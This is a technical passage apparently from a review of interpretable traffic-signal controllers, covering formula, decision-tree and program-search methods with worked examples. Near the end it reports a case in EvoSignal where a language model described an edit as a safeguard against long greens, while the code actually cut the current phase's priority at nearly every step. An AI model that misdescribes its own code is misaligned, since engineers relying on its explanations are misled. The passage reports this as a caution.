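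This invented example counts only stopped vehicles, with weights of 1 and exponents of 0.5. The current phase has queues of 9 and 4 stopped vehicles, so it scores 3 + 2 = 5. The other phase has queues of 16 and 4, which gives 4 + 2 = 6, but changing to it requires an all-red interval, which multiplies its score by 0.8. That reduces the score to 4.8, so the light stays as it is. Three more vehicles in the queue of 16 would raise the score to 5.09, and the light would change.

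The choice between westbound and eastbound green in the first section used a plain sum, without exponents or multipliers. Its sixteen entries were:

| Lanes | Queue | Approaching | Waiting time | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound through | 0.00 | 2.10 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 2.43 |
| Westbound left | 3.64 | 0.77 | 4.65 | 11.04 | 20.10 |
| Eastbound through | 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 1.98 |
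| Eastbound left | 5.32 | 1.67 | 10.34 | 0.00 | 17.33 |

Without the 11.04 for speed in the westbound left-turn lane, westbound's total would fall from 22.53 to 11.49, well below eastbound's 19.31. The light stays westbound because vehicles are still arriving there at speed, even though the eastbound left-turn lane has the largest entry for waiting. An engineer can see this reason and might accept it, since stopping moving traffic is wasteful, or might decide that the people already waiting should come first.

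### What a constant direction guarantees

If the weight on a queue is positive and every other measurement stays the same, there is at most one queue length at which the phase starts to get the green, and it also gets the green at any longer queue. If a test shows that the phase gets the green with 10 vehicles, it will also get the green with 11, 15 or 30. With CoLight, each of those queue lengths would need its own test.

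The definition requires only that the direction of each effect be constant, so a controller that always gave lower priority to longer queues would also be regulatable. An engineer can catch such a mistake by checking the sign of each effect, which is quick compared with testing a neural network.

A more awkward limit is that a longer queue can make a green less likely, even though the function is monotonic in every measurement, because measurements on a street don't change one at a time. Suppose four vehicles have each been stopped for 30 seconds on a two-lane approach and a fifth pulls up. The number stopped rises from 4 to 5 and the number per lane from 2 to 2.5, but the average stopped time falls from 30 seconds to 24. If all the weights and exponents are 1, their values at the start of training, these changes lower the priority by 4.5. An engineer could avoid this by dropping the averages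 from the formula.

Ault and colleagues didn't test whether engineers find regulatable functions interpretable, and their definition would admit some that nobody could read. For example, a neural network with only positive weights and smoothly increasing activation functions would qualify, however many layers it has, because raising any input always raises its output. Their formula is readable mostly because it adds up separate terms, so the effect of one queue doesn't depend on the length of another.

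### DRQ, DRSQ and DRHQ

Ault and colleagues tried to set the formula's weights by using it in place of the network in deep Q-learning. They couldn't reach a reasonable policy, even with artificially light traffic, because the formula is too simple to represent total future reward.

Earlier methods had to finish training a network before they could extract a readable policy from it, so they can't be used if the controller has to learn on a live street. The alternative is to train the network and a readable formula side by side. The formula chooses the phases from the first day, and the network learns Q-values from the results. It can do this because deep Q-learning can learn from actions that another policy chose. At every step, the program adjusts the formula to copy the network on random batches of past experience.

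The three variants differ in what the formula has to copy. In the example from the first section, the Q-values were −200 for switching the light and −216 for keeping it. Suppose the formula scores switching 8 and keeping 3.

- Deep Regulatable Q-learning (DRQ) fits the scores to the Q-values themselves. It treats 8 and 3 as errors of 208 and 219, although they lead to the right choice.
- Deep Regulatable Softmax Q-learning (DRSQ) first turns both sets of numbers into probabilities, so only the gaps between options matter. The formula would need a gap of 16 to match exactly.
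- Deep Regulatable Hardmax Q-learning (DRHQ) sets the target to 1 for the network's preferred phase and 0 for every other. Any scores that put switching clearly on top will do.

A signal controller only has to rank the phases, so DRQ wastes the formula's limited flexibility on matching exact Q-values. DRQ performed so badly that Ault and colleagues left it off their chart. DRHQ had a small but significant advantage over DRSQ in light traffic and none in medium or heavy traffic, so most of the improvement over DRQ came from not matching the exact Q-values.

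However, DRHQ discards useful information about how far apart the values are. A near-tie between −182 and −185 becomes the same 1 and 0 as a choice between −200 and −290, so the formula can't be fitted more closely to the decisions that matter most.

### The Utah experiment

Ault and colleagues tested the variants in SUMO on a model of a busy intersection of two main roads in Murray, Utah. The state transportation department publishes vehicle counts for the intersection at five-minute intervals. The researchers chose three days from 2019, with 45,112, 51,298 and 61,261 vehicles. They simulated each day from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. and repeated every experiment 30 times.

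DRHQ cut delay by up to 19.4% compared with actuated control. In light and medium traffic, it outperformed actuated control after one simulated day of training. With the busiest day's traffic, it needed 20 days of training to do so, which on a real street would mean almost three weeks of worse service than before. The actuated controller was SUMO's standard version with a maximum green of 300 seconds, so a well-tuned one might have narrowed the gap.

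An ordinary neural controller still did better than either DRSQ or DRHQ, probably because of the copying rather than the formula. Ault and colleagues also tuned the same formula with an evolutionary search, which tries many sets of weights and keeps the best. The tuned formula's delay was competitive with the network's on all three days and up to 30% below actuated control, which shows that a rule of this form can be nearly as good as a network. But the search needed 24 simulated days for each update and about 11 years of simulated traffic before its results became stable, and some of the settings it tried failed to clear the traffic at all, so it couldn't be run on a real street. The choice of formula still matters, since two simpler types hadn't cleared all the vehicles by the end of the day even after more than 100 rounds of training.

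The real intersection had more movements than the standard four-way layout, including two left turns that give way to oncoming traffic. Its movements form 11 compatible pairs, and the formula uses 32 parameters for each pair, or 352 in total. Nobody can hold 352 numbers in mind and predict what the light will do. Checking a single complaint is easier, because comparing the phase the controller chose with the one it should have chosen involves 24 terms and two multipliers. The formula is therefore better suited to investigating a decision than to approving the whole controller in advance.

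### VIPER and critical states

Most later work on signals trains a decision tree to copy the network. The tree chooses a phase through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "are more than three vehicles waiting to turn left?", and a tree of depth 4 needs at most four of them for any decision.

The standard method is VIPER, by Bastani and colleagues. The neural policy, called the teacher, first controls the signals in a simulator, and VIPER records each state with the phase the teacher chose. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to these records. The tree then controls the signals, and VIPER records the phase the teacher would have chosen in every state the tree reached. VIPER adds these records to the earlier ones, fits a new tree, and repeats the cycle. At the end, it keeps the tree that performed best in testing.

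The tree has to control the signals during training because its mistakes lead to new traffic conditions. If it holds a green too long, a queue builds up that would never form under the teacher, so the teacher's runs contain no example of how to clear it.

VIPER also favours states where a mistake would be costly. It draws training examples in proportion to

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a)

where V(s) is the value of the teacher's choice and the second term is the Q-value of the worst phase. On a quiet street with three phases, the Q-values might be −20, −21 and −24, a weight of 4. If a queue is about to block the intersection upstream, they might be −200, −215 and −280, a weight of 80. The second state then turns up 20 times as often in training. The weight is only a rough guide, because it looks at the worst possible mistake and not the likely one. With −200, −201 and −280 it would still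 be 80, even if the tree only ever confused the first two phases.

Bastani and colleagues use a small constructed game to prove that the number of agreements with the teacher can be misleading. One copy differs from the teacher at only a tiny share of steps but gets no reward, while another differs at a large share of steps and gets almost as much reward as the teacher. A method that counted disagreements would pick the first copy, and one that added up the reward lost through them would pick the second. The paper's performance guarantee for copying weighted by lost reward doesn't extend to trees, because the way trees are trained breaks one of its assumptions. For trees, VIPER is therefore a heuristic, though it has worked well in practice.

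VIPER produced trees that played a version of the video game Pong perfectly and were a tenth the size of those from its predecessor, DAGGER, which ignores Q-values. VIPER's trees could still have hundreds of nodes. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could verify, which is a looser requirement than being readable by a person. In a simplified Pong, their verification tool found a situation in which the tree would lose, and they fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance.

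### Decision trees at one intersection

Jayawardana, Landler and Wu (2021) applied VIPER to traffic signals in *Mixed Autonomous Supervision in Traffic Signal Control*. In their review, Chen and colleagues classify both the resulting trees and Ault's formulas as auditable by people, but add that researchers still need to find out which of these methods meet signal operators' requirements.

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Decision Tree from Trained Deep Reinforcement Learning in Traffic Signal Control*, extracted trees from a deep Q-learning network that controlled one simulated intersection, with four phases and a decision every five seconds. A tree of depth 5 had 190 parameters, against 1,419 for the network. The network's figure looks too low, because the connections after its first layer alone need 1,396, so the real difference was probably larger. They drew a tree of depth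 3 to show the decision process clearly, but found that accuracy fell as the trees got shallower.

The inputs make these trees harder to interpret than their size suggests. The network received a grid of road cells within 150 metres of the intersection, each marked occupied or empty, so each split in a tree tests a single cell rather than a queue. A tree of depth 5 checks at most five cells before choosing a phase, so vehicles anywhere else have no effect on that decision.

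Zhu and colleagues describe their method as VIPER, but it leaves out two of VIPER's main steps. They took the training data from 20 runs controlled by the teacher, never let the tree control the signals during training, and gave no extra weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. A later study used this simpler kind of copying as a baseline for groups of intersections, where it did much worse than every version of VIPER.

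### HydraViper

*Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) introduces HydraViper, a version of VIPER for several intersections. Copying a neural policy is harder in this setting because each decision tree has to work alongside other imperfect trees. A tree trained to rely on a neighbouring intersection releasing vehicles in good time may fail if that intersection's tree releases them late.

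Before HydraViper, IVIPER trained each decision tree separately, which is simple but doesn't coordinate them. *MAVIPER* (2022) trained them jointly, which takes much more computation. HydraViper trains the trees separately but chooses their training examples together. It averages the teachers' Q-values across a group of intersections and calculates the difference between the best and worst combinations of phases. It then trains all the trees in the group on the moments when this difference is largest, because that is when their joint choice matters most.

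HydraViper also reduces the amount of simulation, which takes up most of the training time. It drops examples in which the choice of phase makes almost no difference, and runs new simulations only to replace them. When it picks the final trees, it tests promising candidates more times and obviously poor ones only a few times.

Chen, Milani and colleagues tested it in SUMO on rush-hour traffic at three signals in Cologne and seven in Ingolstadt. They trained decision trees of depth 4 to copy MPLight, an existing neural controller.

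| Controller | Cologne: queue length | Cologne: run time | Ingolstadt: queue length | Ingolstadt: run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 18.9 ± 2.5 | – | 23.0 ± 1.1 | – |
| IVIPER | 22.1 ± 2.9 | 9.4 hours | 21.5 ± 2.1 | 21.1 hours |
| MAVIPER | 25.9 ± 5.2 | 10.4 hours | 24.3 ± 2.5 | 16.3 hours |
| HydraViper | 16.7 ± 1.5 | 3.8 hours | 19.8 ± 1.5 | 3.1 hours |
| HydraViper, a tenth of the simulation runs | 18.8 ± 3.7 | 0.5 hours | 21.9 ± 1.6 | 1.8 hours |

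In Cologne, the ranges for HydraViper and its teacher, MPLight, overlap, so the trees did about as well as the teacher or better. In Ingolstadt, HydraViper's queues were 14% shorter than MPLight's, and the ranges don't overlap. HydraViper can beat its teacher because it builds 100 sets of trees and keeps the one that does best in the simulator. Part of the improvement may come from that selection rather than from what the trees learned from MPLight.

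One of the Ingolstadt trees has ten questions and eleven endings. The first question is whether more than one vehicle is queuing to turn left from the westbound side street. If so, the tree mostly gives a green light to turning traffic from the side street. Otherwise, it mostly gives one to north–south traffic on the main road. Each question is about the queue for a particular movement, so an engineer could check the answer using a camera.

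Four of the ten concern that same left-turn queue, with cut-offs between 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 6 and 7 vehicles. The method allows a tree to give a phase green at four vehicles and take it away at seven, so a tree lacks the guarantee that Ault and colleagues built into their formula. But it is short enough for an engineer to find such a reversal by following the branches.

Because each intersection has its own tree, an engineer has more to read as the road network grows. A tree of depth 4 can have 15 questions, so seven intersections could need 105 and the 196 in Manhattan nearly 3,000. But an engineer can edit one tree and leave the other 195 alone, which CoLight's shared neural network doesn't allow. The edit would still affect traffic at neighbouring intersections.

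Training also becomes harder as groups of intersections grow. Seven intersections in Ingolstadt have 1,944 possible combinations of phases. Splitting them into two groups reduced the larger group's combinations to 72 and cut the run time by up to 47%, while queues stayed similar. Chen, Milani and colleagues believed that no one had applied interpretable multi-agent reinforcement learning to a coordinated team of more than seven.

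They didn't test whether engineers understand the trees, and they say user studies are needed. The nearest evidence comes from outside traffic control. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared trees, lists of rules and neural networks in a user study. Chen, Milani and colleagues cite it as evidence that shallow trees are easier to understand than networks.

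### EcoLight's table and thresholds

If a network has only two inputs, a table can show all its decisions, so there is no need to fit a tree to it. *EcoLight* (Chauhan, Bansal and Sen, 2020) uses this method for intersections in Delhi with cheap hardware and poor network connections. Its 162-parameter network receives the traffic density on the approach with the green light and the total density on the other approaches, then either keeps the current phase or moves to the next.

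Chauhan and colleagues divided both densities into steps, ran the trained network on every combination, and stored the answers in a table. Traffic experts can inspect the whole table before it is deployed. The researchers report that the traffic authorities they worked with much preferred this to a network that was free to choose its actions unsupervised. They call this evidence anecdotal, but it comes from people planning a real installation, and few other papers on readable controllers have evidence of that kind.

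They also scored each network for consistency, meaning that a network that keeps the green at one combination of densities should also keep it when the green approach is busier or the others are quieter. This is similar to Ault and colleagues' constant direction, but training only favors consistency without guaranteeing it, and the score also specifies which direction is right. Tables from the most consistent networks did slightly better than the original network, even though dividing the densities into steps loses detail. On 48 New York intersections, the average time per vehicle was 316 seconds with the table, 323 with the network and 311 with CoLight.

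Some controllers had too little memory even for a table. For these, Chauhan and colleagues plotted how often a one-input network changed the light and wrote a rule that gives a similar curve. The green stays on as long as its approach has at least 17% of the traffic at the intersection. Below 17%, the green's time limit is the approach's share of the traffic multiplied by a 150-second cycle, so an approach with 10% of the traffic would lose the green after 15 seconds. A refined version lengthens the cycle when the intersection is busy.

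The refined rule took 362 seconds on the New York network, about 14% more than the table but well below the 465 for SOTL and 769 for max-pressure control. On one of the Delhi datasets, it beat the table. In this case, a person copied the neural network by looking at a graph of its behaviour, which would be impossible with CoLight's 165 inputs.

### When the copy disagrees with its teacher

Disagreement between the tree and the network matters less in distillation than in a post-hoc explanation. MARLens fits trees to networks that still control the signals, so wherever a tree and its network differ, the tree describes the signal's behavior incorrectly. In distillation, the tree itself controls the signal, so it describes that behavior correctly even where the network would have chosen differently, though traffic can get worse.

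Results for the teacher can't be assumed to hold for the copy, so the copy needs its own tests even if the two agree on most decisions. With a decision every 20 seconds, a tree that agrees with its teacher 95% of the time still differs nine times an hour. Those differences have little effect if the teacher rated both choices almost equally, but the tree could perform much worse than the network if they all come when a queue is about to block the next intersection.

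Small policies cannot copy every teacher well. A tree of depth 4 can distinguish at most 16 situations, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree that approximates its teacher poorly also performs poorly. HydraViper's trees did well at seven intersections, but success on one task is weak evidence about another. MAVIPER's trees did better than IVIPER's on two simple navigation games but worse on both traffic networks.

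A close copy repeats the teacher's mistakes. The MARLens user found a controller that left a few vehicles stranded, and a tree that copied it accurately would have stranded them too. But an engineer would be more likely to notice the fault in the tree and could correct it there without retraining.

The copy also leaves out the teacher's predictions, which were in its Q-values, because distillation keeps only the choices based on them. An engineer can see from the Ingolstadt tree that the second left-turning vehicle makes a difference, but not why the cut-off is there or what queues the teacher predicted on either side of it.

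*In Search of Trees*, by Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, raises the more basic objection that an accurate teacher may be hard to obtain. Xing and colleagues' ten runs of CoLight in Jinan produced very uneven travel times, which shows that the problem can arise with signals. An agency would have to train and test several networks before it had one worth copying.

The alternative is to learn the readable policy without a teacher. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, trees trained directly on rewards earned up to seven times as much reward as trees fitted to a batch of recorded decisions. Chen, Milani and colleagues reply that training trees directly tends to be unstable and reduce performance. The sevenfold figure also comes from a comparison with an ordinary fitted tree, which, like the one in Zhu and colleagues' study, was never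 trained on the situations its own mistakes led to.

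## Searching directly for readable control rules

Distillation needs a good neural network to copy, and training doesn't always produce one. Several research groups therefore leave the network out. They define a small language of formulas or programs that people can read, automatically test hundreds or thousands of them in a traffic simulator, and keep the one that performs best.

### The case against a neural teacher

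Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *π-Light* that imitation may keep a program from outperforming the network it copies. In Ingolstadt, however, HydraViper's trees produced shorter queues than the network they copied.

A stronger argument for direct search is that it can optimize average travel time itself, because it needs only one score for a whole simulated run. Neural controllers learn from substitutes for travel time, such as queue length, and a policy that copies a neural controller inherits its substitute. Liao and colleagues give this as a reason for SymLight, since road agencies judge signals by system-wide results such as travel time, throughput and emissions.

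A search can find only rules that its language can express. It also has to let each bad candidate control traffic for a full run before discarding it. An agency therefore couldn't run the search on a live street, where Ault and colleagues hoped to train their formulas.

π-Light needs a manageable amount of simulation, about 450 runs, which at an hour each come to 19 days of simulated traffic. Ault and colleagues' evolutionary search used about 11 years of simulated traffic, but it had to set 352 numbers, while the two π-Light programs that Gu and colleagues printed contain two numbers and three numbers.

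### One score for each movement

The searches borrow their structure from max-pressure control. A priority function f scores each movement from the traffic on its lanes. The controller adds up the scores of the movements in each phase, and the phase with the highest total gets green:

P(phase) = Σ f(movement)

In max-pressure control, f is the movement's pressure. The searches keep the sum and look for a better f.

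These methods differ in what they score. π-Light and SymLight score each pairing of an incoming lane with an exit lane, so a movement onto a three-lane road has three scores. GPLight+ gives each movement one score based on all its lanes. EvoSignal's programs have a looser structure and score each phase from totals over its movements.

The same f applies to every movement, phase and intersection, so an engineer only has to read one rule for a whole city. Because each total is a sum, the engineer can also see which movement contributed most to it.

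An engineer can spot two gaps in these rules from the list of inputs, before reading any formula. In π-Light, GPLight+ and SymLight, f receives only measurements of the vehicles on each lane. It doesn't receive the current phase, so the rule doesn't account for the seconds lost when the light changes. It also doesn't receive waiting times, so a lone car on a side street can lose every comparison, as it can under max-pressure control.

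### Building a program one edit at a time

A π-Light program starts with a priority of zero and changes it line by line. Each line can add or subtract a vehicle count, or a count multiplied by a constant. A line can also be inside an "if" or "if–else" whose condition compares one count with a constant. The counts can cover all vehicles on a lane, waiting vehicles, or vehicles within a chosen distance of the intersection. Gu and colleagues left out products of two counts to keep the programs interpretable.

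Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo, explores the possible programs. Each point in the search tree is a complete program, and each branch is a small edit. The search can add a line, put a constant in front of a count, or place an existing line inside an "if" or an "if–else". It starts from an empty program and repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

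r + C·√(ln N / n)

Here r is the best reward found along that branch, n is the number of times the search has tried the branch, N is the number of visits to the program the branch starts from, and C is a constant, which Gu and colleagues set to 0.5. The second term favours rarely tried branches. In an invented example with rewards from 0 to 1, the search has visited a program 100 times. One edit has a best reward of 0.95 after 50 tries, so it scores 0.95 + 0.15 = 1.10. Another has a best reward of 0.90 after five tries and scores 0.90 + 0.48 = 1.38, so the search tries the second edit again.

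Each new program then controls the signals for one simulated run. Its reward is 1 divided by the average travel time. The search also records this reward for each program that the new one grew from, if it is higher than that program's previous best. Using the best result instead of the average makes sense because the aim is to find one very good program.

The search sets the constants separately, using 4 to 10 trial runs per program. A threshold in a finished program is therefore the best of the few values tried, and a nearby value might work as well. To keep programs short, Gu and colleagues allow at most six elements in a sequence and two levels of nesting.

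### A jump at the thirteenth vehicle

The best program for one Hangzhou intersection has three instructions:

1. Add the number of vehicles waiting on the incoming lane.
2. Add the number of vehicles within 150 metres on the incoming lane.
3. If more than 12 vehicles are on the exit lane, subtract the number of vehicles on the exit lane.

A vehicle waiting within 150 metres counts twice, and one still approaching within that distance counts once. This example uses invented counts for an intersection with two phases and one exit lane per movement.

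| Movement | Waiting | Within 150 m | On the exit lane | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southbound | 8 | 11 | 12 | 19 |
| Northbound | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Westbound | 5 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| Eastbound | 4 | 6 | 3 | 10 |

North–south totals 27 and east–west totals 22, so north–south gets green. If one more vehicle enters the southbound exit lane, the count there rises from 12 to 13 and the third instruction takes effect. Southbound's priority drops by 13, from 19 to 6, which lowers the north–south total to 14, so east–west gets green. A fourteenth vehicle would lower southbound's priority by only 1 more.

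An engineer has good reason to question this jump. The twelfth vehicle on the exit lane adds no penalty, but the thirteenth adds 13, although traffic has barely changed. A detector that miscounts by one vehicle could change the light. If the count hovers around the threshold, the light could also switch back and forth, with three seconds of yellow each time.

The jump comes partly from the language, in which a π-Light program can subtract a count or a multiple of it but not the number of vehicles above 12. An engineer can write that subtraction by hand. The thirteenth vehicle would then subtract 1, southbound would have a priority of 18, and north–south would keep the green. The engineer would still have to simulate the edited program, because the search chose the original for its effect on travel time.

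Readers also can't tell from the program how much training experience the threshold is based on. Gu and colleagues trained it on a single intersection, where no second signal could hold vehicles back on the exit lane. The training therefore included few blocked exits, although they report that programs trained there also worked well in other cities.

The Hangzhou program always responds to each count in the same direction, as Ault and colleagues required, but the best program for Manhattan doesn't. It adds to the priority the number of waiting vehicles if the incoming lane has more than 10 vehicles, and otherwise the number within 200 metres. Suppose the lane has 10 vehicles, all within 200 metres, of which two are waiting, and the exit lane is empty. The priority is 10, but it falls to 2 when an eleventh vehicle enters the lane. Gu and colleagues ruled out products to avoid interactions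 between counts, but this "if" creates one, because the number of vehicles on the lane determines which other count is used. Nobody could find an equivalent flaw by reading CoLight's parameters, but this one is easy to find because the program is so short.

### Breeding formulas

*GPLight+* (Liao, Mei and Zhang, 2025) uses genetic programming to evolve formulas that control traffic signals. The search starts with 100 random formulas, each a tree with arithmetic operations at the branching points and traffic counts or constants at the tips. Each formula controls a simulated network for an hour. To choose each parent, the search draws three formulas at random and picks the one with the shortest average travel time. Most new formulas come from swapping parts between two parents, and the rest mainly from random changes. The search always keeps the best formula unchanged.

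In the paper's notation, W is the number of waiting vehicles on a lane and C is the total number of vehicles on it. 0 marks the incoming lane, and 1, 2 and 3 mark the left-turn, straight and right-turn lanes of the exit road. If the parent rules are W0 + C0 and C1 − C3, swapping W0 with C1 produces C1 + C0 and W0 − C3. The second new rule is sensible because it favours long queues unless the right-turn lane ahead is full. The search runs about 5,100 simulations over 51 generations, which took about 25 hours on 20 processors for the 196 intersections in Manhattan.

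An earlier version, GPLight (2024), evolved one formula for a whole phase, with the phase's two movements in a fixed order, so swapping them could change the score. For example, a hypothetical formula that counts the first queue double would give queues of 10 and 4 a score of 24, but queues of 4 and 10 a score of 18. The same left-turn queue could also count for more in one phase than in another, which would be hard to explain to a resident. GPLight+ evolves a formula for a single movement, applies it to both and adds the results, so their order doesn't affect the score.

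This restriction makes the rules easier to explain, and it also made good rules easier to find because it halves the number of inputs to search through. GPLight can in principle find every formula that GPLight+ can, but GPLight+ had significantly shorter travel times on five of six datasets.

One formula that GPLight+ evolved for 16 intersections in Hangzhou is

f = 0.9·W0 + 0.1·C0

Since C0 includes the waiting vehicles, each of them counts as 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and each moving vehicle counts as 0.1. The rule gives green to the phase with the most waiting vehicles, counting ten approaching vehicles as one waiting vehicle.

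The formula leaves out the exit road. In the example from the first section, max-pressure control chose east–west because the road beyond the southbound queue already held 10 vehicles. If no other vehicles are approaching, this formula chooses north–south by 19 waiting vehicles to 11 and sends traffic towards the fuller road. Liao and colleagues suggest that counting only incoming traffic may be enough in fairly small networks where congestion is unlikely to spread from one intersection to the next. That condition isn't in the formula, so an engineer given only the formula wouldn't know about it.

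People can read a term in a formula without knowing why it is there. C3, the number of vehicles on the exit road's right-turn lane, appeared often in the best formulas and usually lowered the priority. Right-turning traffic needs no green in these simulations, so it isn't obvious why this lane should matter more than the others. Liao and colleagues suggest that a full right-turn lane is a sign of severe congestion ahead. This is plausible, but it is a guess, like Wei and colleagues' explanation of IntelliLight's behaviour at 3:00. Unlike with IntelliLight, though, an engineer can delete C3 from the formula and measure the effect.

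### Formulas as lists of symbols

SymLight, by the same three researchers, returns to Monte Carlo tree search but builds formulas one symbol at a time. It writes each formula as a list that describes the tree level by level from the top. The list [+, −, ×, WO, WI, WI] begins with a plus sign, which needs two parts. These are a minus sign, which takes one input, and a multiplication sign, which takes two. The remaining symbols fill those places in order, so the formula is

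−WO + WI × WI

where WI and WO are the shares of the intersection's vehicles that are waiting on the incoming and exit lanes.

To check whether a list is complete, the program adds up the inputs its symbols need, adds 1, and subtracts the length of the list. The result is the number of missing inputs. After the first three symbols, it is 5 + 1 − 3 = 3. After all six, it is 5 + 1 − 6 = 0, so the list is complete. At each step, the search can choose from eight traffic measurements and six operations, and a formula can contain at most six operations.

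Most random ways of finishing a half-built formula are poor. SymLight therefore keeps a table of which symbols stood directly below which others in the ten best formulas so far, and prefers the common combinations:

probability = (count + 1) / (total count + number of options)

Suppose those ten formulas contain 20 symbols directly below a multiplication sign, and six of them are DI. Each of the 14 options has 1 added to its count so that every option remains possible. The next symbol below a multiplication sign is then DI with a probability of (6 + 1)/(20 + 14), or about 21%. If all 14 options were equally likely, the probability would be about 7%.

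For a single intersection in Hangzhou, the search found the priority function

f = LI × DI²

LI is the number of vehicles on the incoming lane divided by the combined capacity of the incoming and exit lanes. DI is the number of vehicles close enough to get through the intersection during one green, divided by the total number of vehicles at the intersection. Liao and colleagues interpret the formula as giving priority to lanes with many vehicles close to the intersection.

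That is correct, but the square can also favor one long queue over two shorter ones that hold more vehicles in total. Suppose all lanes have the same capacity and every vehicle is close enough to cross in one green. LI and DI are then both proportional to queue length, so each lane's priority grows with the cube of its queue length. A phase with a single queue of 8 scores 8³ = 512 units, while a phase with two queues of 6 scores 6³ + 6³ = 432. The first phase gets green, although the second would release 12 vehicles instead of 8. An engineer might accept this because long queues are more likely to block the street behind them, or might replace the square with plain DI. With plain DI, the scores would be 64 and 72, and the second phase would get green.

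The formula also doesn't distinguish waiting vehicles from moving ones or count vehicles on the exit lane, although the search could have used four measurements of that lane. Those measurements may have had little value in training because there was no second intersection to cause a jam. LI does include the exit lane's capacity, but this number doesn't change when the lane fills up.

SymLight found a second formula for the same intersection, LI × min(DI, DI²). Because DI is never greater than 1, the minimum is always DI², so the two formulas always give the same result. A reader who missed this might spend time looking for traffic conditions in which the formula switches from DI² to DI.

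### Programs that a language model rewrites

Random edits and swaps don't use what people know about traffic. *EvoSignal* (2026) describes a search in which a large language model (a neural network trained to produce text and code) makes the edits instead. Once the search is over, the finished program runs the signals without the language model.

Every program has three parts. The first calculates features such as pressure and the number of waiting vehicles, the second turns them into a priority for each phase, and the third can adjust the priorities according to traffic elsewhere in the network. The search begins with 11 programs written with the help of a language model, each based on a known idea such as max-pressure control or fair treatment of all phases. It then makes 200 attempts to improve on them. In each attempt, the language model receives an existing program, its results in simulation,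 a diagnosis of where and when queues built up, and summaries of other programs with different strengths. It replies with edits to the code, and the simulator tests the new version on 12 intersections in Jinan.

The score for each program combines travel time, queue length and waiting time. With EvoSignal's default weights for these three, the best program begins by calculating a demand term for each phase:

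b = (1 − d)·E + 0.8·Q + 0.4·V

E is a variant of pressure, Q the number of waiting vehicles and V the number approaching. The value d rises from 0 to 1 as the number of vehicles on the exit roads rises from 0 to 15, so pressure matters less when the exits are busy. The priority is then

q = [b·(1 + 0.5·O)·(1 + 0.3·C) + 0.8·max(A − 4, 0)·(1 + 0.2·Q)]·(1 + 0.02·N)

O measures how full the phase's fullest incoming lane is, and C measures how full the whole intersection is. A is the number of decisions since the controller last chose the phase, and N is the number of vehicles at the intersection. Finally, the program multiplies the current phase's priority by 0.4 and every other phase's by 0.95.

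A person can inspect all of these rules, so the program meets the definition of a readable controller, but inspecting it takes much more work than inspecting LI × DI². That work is useful because it shows what the term with A does. The term deals with the forgotten car on the side street by giving a phase more priority the longer the controller passes it over, but it does so even if nobody is waiting. With Q = 0 and A = 10, the term is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, as much as six waiting vehicles add through 0.8·Q in the demand term. The program can therefore give green to an empty road while other drivers wait. An engineer could prevent this by applying the term only when Q is above zero.

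The last multipliers are also surprising because they favor changing the light. If the current phase has a priority of 20 and another has 9, the program compares 0.4 × 20 = 8 with 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 and changes the light. Most engineers would expect the multipliers to favor staying, since each change adds five seconds of yellow. The paper's definition of waiting time may partly explain why they favor changing. As in IntelliLight's reward, the count restarts from zero when a driver moves up a little, so frequent changes keep the individual recorded waits short. The program did better against other controllers on waiting time than on travel time.

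The third part of the program has little effect, though it appears to coordinate neighbouring intersections. One of its terms lowers every phase's priority by the same amount when neighbouring intersections are busier, so it can never change which phase is highest. The other term favours the main direction of travel in the network. With its multiplier at the minimum of 0.1, it adds at most 0.03 when there is positive pressure in both directions. A single extra waiting vehicle adds at least 0.32 through the demand term, so the network term can change the choice mainly when phases are nearly tied. The factor (1 + 0.02·N) is also the same for every phase and has almost no effect on the choice.

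### When the code differs from its description

A language model can help readers understand a long program by explaining its edits in plain words, but *EvoSignal* warns that the code may behave differently from the explanation. One of the edits recorded in the paper is an example.

In the 92nd attempt, the diagnosis suggested making the program more sensitive to heavy congestion. The language model restored a simpler formula that had done well earlier. It wrote that the new code included a safeguard against long greens, which would lower the current phase's priority after six steps. The code sets MAX_GREEN_STEPS to 6, but the controller measures the length of a green in seconds. From the second decision on, the current phase has always been green for at least 25 seconds, so the condition is always true and the code cuts that phase's priority to 30% every time.

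The edit still improved all three traffic measures, and average travel time fell from 277.7 to 276.4 seconds. The search scores programs only on their results, so it didn't reject this one for containing a misleading name. An engineer who trusted the name would expect long greens and then see the light change at nearly every opportunity. To find the mistake, the engineer would need to know the units of a variable, which aren't shown in the line of code.

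Lei, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SignalClaw*, make written explanations a formal part of the controller. Their language model produces a description of the strategy, guidance on what to do in different situations, and the code. They found that asking for the description and guidance made the search more efficient. But only the code runs in the simulator, so a candidate is not penalized for a false description. In this respect the description is similar to a post-hoc explanation, but it has the advantage that an engineer can compare it with the code.

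SignalClaw also evolves separate rules for ambulances, accidents, buses, congestion and normal traffic. The researchers wrote a fixed priority order, with ambulances first, to determine which rule applies when several of these occur together. This order is easy to read and doesn't depend on the search. Lei and colleagues claim that π-Light and SymLight can't express this kind of conditional logic. π-Light can, since its Hangzhou program contains an "if", but neither system receives information about ambulances or buses.

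### Longer programs and untested parts

Evolved programs tend to grow. SignalClaw's rules began as simple weighted sums and grew into code with conditions and combinations of several measurements. A search that rewards only performance will keep any addition that helps a little, and harmless additions can survive too. π-Light and SymLight limit this growth with fixed caps, and GPLight+ limits the depth of its trees, though a tree with six levels can still hold dozens of terms.

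The program EvoSignal started from raised the priority of neglected phases and discouraged very long greens. The finished program's average travel time was only 2.24% lower, with queues 5.52% shorter and waiting times 7.91% lower. An agency might prefer to stop the search early, since some engineers would give up those gains for a rule they could explain from memory.

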